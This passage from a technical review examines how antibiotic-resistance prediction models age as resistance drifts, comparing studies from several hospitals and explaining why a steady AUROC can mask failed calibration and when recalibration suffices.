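The steepest fall in performance came in a much smaller study. Luchian, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)*, predicted which *Acinetobacter* infections would resist every drug the laboratory tested. *Acinetobacter* often infects intensive care patients. The model's AUROC was 0.924 in cross-validation on infections from 2020 to 2023, but 0.586 on infections from 2024. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Between the two periods, the share of infections that resisted every tested drug fell from 75.7% to 37.6%.

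The study has serious weaknesses, so this result is weaker evidence of ageing than it looks. The paper gives the number of infections from 2024 as 60 in some places and 93 in others, and a separate table lists a score of 0.671 instead of 0.586 for the same type of model. The model had 65 inputs but, by one of the paper's counts, only 177 training infections, and just 43 of those were not resistant to everything. With so few examples, a model can easily learn chance patterns.

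A more serious problem is that the inputs included the laboratory's results for 25 antibiotics. Those results already determine whether an infection resists all the drugs, so a simple rule could have given the right answer in any year. They also arrive too late to guide empirical treatment. The most influential input was the result for ampicillin-sulbactam, whose link with full resistance was the reverse of that for nearly all the other drugs. Luchian and colleagues note that this could be a labelling error. The collapse is better evidence that a good cross-validation score can mislead than of how quickly a sound model becomes outdated.

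### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the model used | Time from training to last test | Change in resistance | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Patient history, recent local resistance rates | 2 years | Little | None detected |
| Wang and colleagues | Mass spectra, age, sex, type of sample | 8 months | Slow rise | No downward trend |
| Wiesmann and colleagues | Mass spectra | 18 months | Mostly little | AUROC down by 0.10 to 0.25 in three examples |
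| Luchian and colleagues | Patient details, laboratory results | 1 year | Fell by half | AUROC down from 0.924 to 0.586 |

Much of the difference between Oxford and Münster is probably due to the type of information the models used. In Oxford, the most useful input for nearly every drug was the time since the patient last had bacteria that resisted it. Someone who carried resistant bacteria a few months ago is likely to carry them again, whichever strain is common that year. A mass spectrum instead shows the proteins of one particular strain, and the range that laboratories measure leaves out some of the proteins that cause resistance. The protein behind oxacillin resistance in *S. aureus*, for example, is almost four times heavier than the upper limit of that range. Models that use spectra may therefore rely partly on recognising strains that happened to be resistant in the training year.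 When new strains replace these, the patterns no longer predict resistance, even if the overall resistance rate stays the same.

The Taiwanese models also used mass spectra, but they were trained on four years of data instead of one. They had more than ten times as many *Klebsiella* samples as Münster had for 2023, and these probably covered a wider range of strains. They also used the patient's age, which was one of their strongest inputs. Their test ended after eight months, so their performance might have declined later.

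This evidence doesn't fully establish whether accuracy falls because a model is out of date or because newer cases are harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual measures can't separate the two causes. If resistant and susceptible strains have become more alike, a newly trained model would also do worse. The Oxford study addressed this problem by testing old and retrained models on the same patients. The Münster follow-up tracked only the models from 2023, so retraining might not have reversed all of their decline.

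### A steady AUROC can hide unsafe advice

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while every predicted probability becomes wrong. Suppose a hospital recommends a drug if the predicted risk of resistance is below 10%, the limit that the INSPIRE trials used. When the developers trained the model, 10% of infections resisted the drug, and the model correctly gives a certain patient a risk of 8%. Resistance then rises to 30%. If resistant infections still occur in the same kinds of patients as before, only more often, Bayes' rule gives the new risk:

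$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{0.30/0.70}{0.10/0.90}$$

The old odds are 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. Multiplying by 3.86 gives 0.335, a probability of 25%. The model still predicts 8%, so the hospital still recommends a drug that will not work against the bacteria in one in four such patients. For a patient just below the limit, the true risk is almost 30%. To keep its original standard, the hospital would have to lower the limit to a predicted risk of about 2.8%.

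The AUROC doesn't change in this example because it compares resistant infections with susceptible ones, regardless of how many there are of each. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would miss the problem.

The model's *calibration* has failed, meaning that its predicted probabilities no longer match how often resistance occurs. A recommender needs good calibration because it compares drugs as well as patients. If it predicts an 8% risk of resistance to one drug and a 12% risk for another, it will prefer the first. If the true risks are now 25% and 12%, it recommends the worse drug, even though the model for each drug may still rank patients as well as before. Howard and colleagues' recommender multiplies each drug's overall score by the probability that the drug will work, so any error in that probability distorts the comparison.

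Studies outside antibiotics show that calibration can worsen faster than ranking. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUROC of a model that was never retrained fell from 0.852 to 0.799 between 2019 and 2024, while its calibration error almost quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the calibration error in 2024 was 1.78. In *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a model still had an AUROC of 0.88 on 152 later patients, but its probabilities were too high on average and too extreme. The share of patients with moderate-to-severe thirst had hardly changed, so a stable outcome rate does not guarantee good calibration.

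Antibiotic models can have similar trouble with cut-offs. One of the Taiwanese models had an apparently good AUROC of 0.85, but at the cut-off that worked best on its training data, it wrongly labelled 53% of the later susceptible samples as resistant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting rather than drift, but the problem was still not visible in the AUROC. The error was much smaller in Oxford. Yuan and colleagues chose cut-offs meant to match how often doctors used each drug, but in the later years the models would have given ceftriaxone to 18% of patients instead of 14%.

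Few researchers check whether models trained on old records give worse antibiotic advice. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies that used AI against antibiotic resistance. All of them reported how well their models distinguished between cases, but only 23% assessed calibration. The selection favoured studies that had tested their models on outside data, so the percentage may be even lower across the whole field.

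### When recalibration is enough

*Recalibration* adjusts a model's probabilities to match recent results and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The simplest version multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, as in the Bayes calculation. A second version also pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle or pushes them further apart. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible and replaces the predictions with a series of steps fitted to the recent results, without ever reversing the order of two patients.

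The simplest version of this correction needs little data. If 30 of the last 100 cultures were resistant to the drug, the 95% confidence interval for the resistance rate would be about 21% to 39%. The corrected risk for the patient whose predicted risk was 8% would then be between 17% and 33%. That range is wide, but all of it is above the hospital's 10% limit. A hospital with 50 cultures a week could make this correction after two weeks, long before it had enough new records to train another model.

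Recalibration is enough when resistance still affects the same kinds of patients and only its frequency has changed, but not when a new strain reaches different patients. In the earlier example of two patient groups, 10% of infections resisted a drug among patients with no history of resistance and 40% among those with such a history, or 16% overall. If a new strain raised the first group's rate to 40% as well, multiplying everyone's odds by the same number would wrongly change the two predictions to 28% and 70%. Isotonic regression would correctly set both to 40%, but the model would then give every patient the same prediction, which is no more useful than an up-to-date antibiogram.

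The Romanian study shows the same limit. Luchian and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct the predicted probabilities for the 2024 infections. They measured the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for resistant to everything, 0 otherwise). The score fell from 0.326 to 0.207, where lower is better. Predicting 37.6% for every patient would have scored 0.235, so most of the improvement came from matching the new average. They also fitted and tested the correction on the same infections, which makes it look better than it would on new ones. Retraining with the first fifth of the 2024 infections, fewer than 20 cases, left the AUROC at 0.584.

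In Münster, recalibration could have brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed resistance rates, but it could not have restored the model's lost ability to distinguish resistant samples. Wiesmann and colleagues recommend retraining such models twice a year. For a model based on patient history, a hospital could reasonably recalibrate often and retrain less often, as long as it checks that the model still ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones.

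### An advantage that other treatments lack

Antibiotic models are unusually easy to check because laboratories also test cultures against drugs the patients never took. Kanjilal and colleagues counted their 1,066 successes this way, and a hospital can repeat the check every month with new cultures.

A recommender for sepsis fluids or insulin doses has no such test. If its advice gets worse over time, the hospital has to detect the decline with the same uncertain estimates it used to approve the recommender. The stable results from Oxford are therefore weak evidence about treatments outside infectious disease. Even Howard and colleagues' recommender has this problem for toxic reactions and *C. difficile*, because its models of those outcomes learn only from the drugs that patients actually took.

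Of 252,849 blood cultures in Oxford, only 9.6% grew anything, and 2.8% grew Enterobacterales. Yuan and colleagues had to train and test their model on these positive cultures, but a doctor would use it before knowing whether a culture will be positive. Its accuracy for everyone else with a suspected infection remains unknown. If the kinds of patients who have positive cultures change over time, a model could also become less accurate in ways that tests on those cultures don't show.

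### How researchers could settle the question

The best test would compare models of different ages on the same patients. Researchers could take ten years of dated culture results from many hospitals and train a new model for each hospital every year. In each later year, they would compare models one, three and five years old with a newly trained one, the current antibiogram and the doctors' own choices. If accuracy fell for the old and new models alike, that would suggest the cases had become harder, while a gap between them would suggest the old models had become outdated.

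All the models would need the same number of training records, since otherwise an older model might do worse simply because it had learned from fewer patients. No patient should have records in both the training and test data, and the researchers should check separately how much the results depend on closely related strains. They would also need to apply the same breakpoints to every year's data. Testing each old model with and without recalibration would show how much of the lost performance a hospital could recover by recalibration alone.

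The main result should be the share of patients for whom the recommended drug would not have worked, with calibration and AUROC as supporting evidence. One culture can test every model's choice, so the comparison needs fewer patients. Suppose the old model's choice fails and the fresh model's works in 4% of patients, and the reverse happens in 2%. About 1,200 cultures would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two models had to advise different patients, with failure rates of 12% and 10%, the study would need about 3,800 patients for each model.

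An average over all hospitals and drugs would be misleading, because resistance is stable in most of them most of the time. Researchers should report results separately for places where a new strain took over. If five-year-old models with simple recalibration did as well as newly trained ones even there, old records would be a sound basis for choosing antibiotics, and routine recalibration would be enough to handle drift. If one-year-old models often gave worse advice than the current antibiogram, a hospital would have little reason to rely on a guarantee based on even older records.
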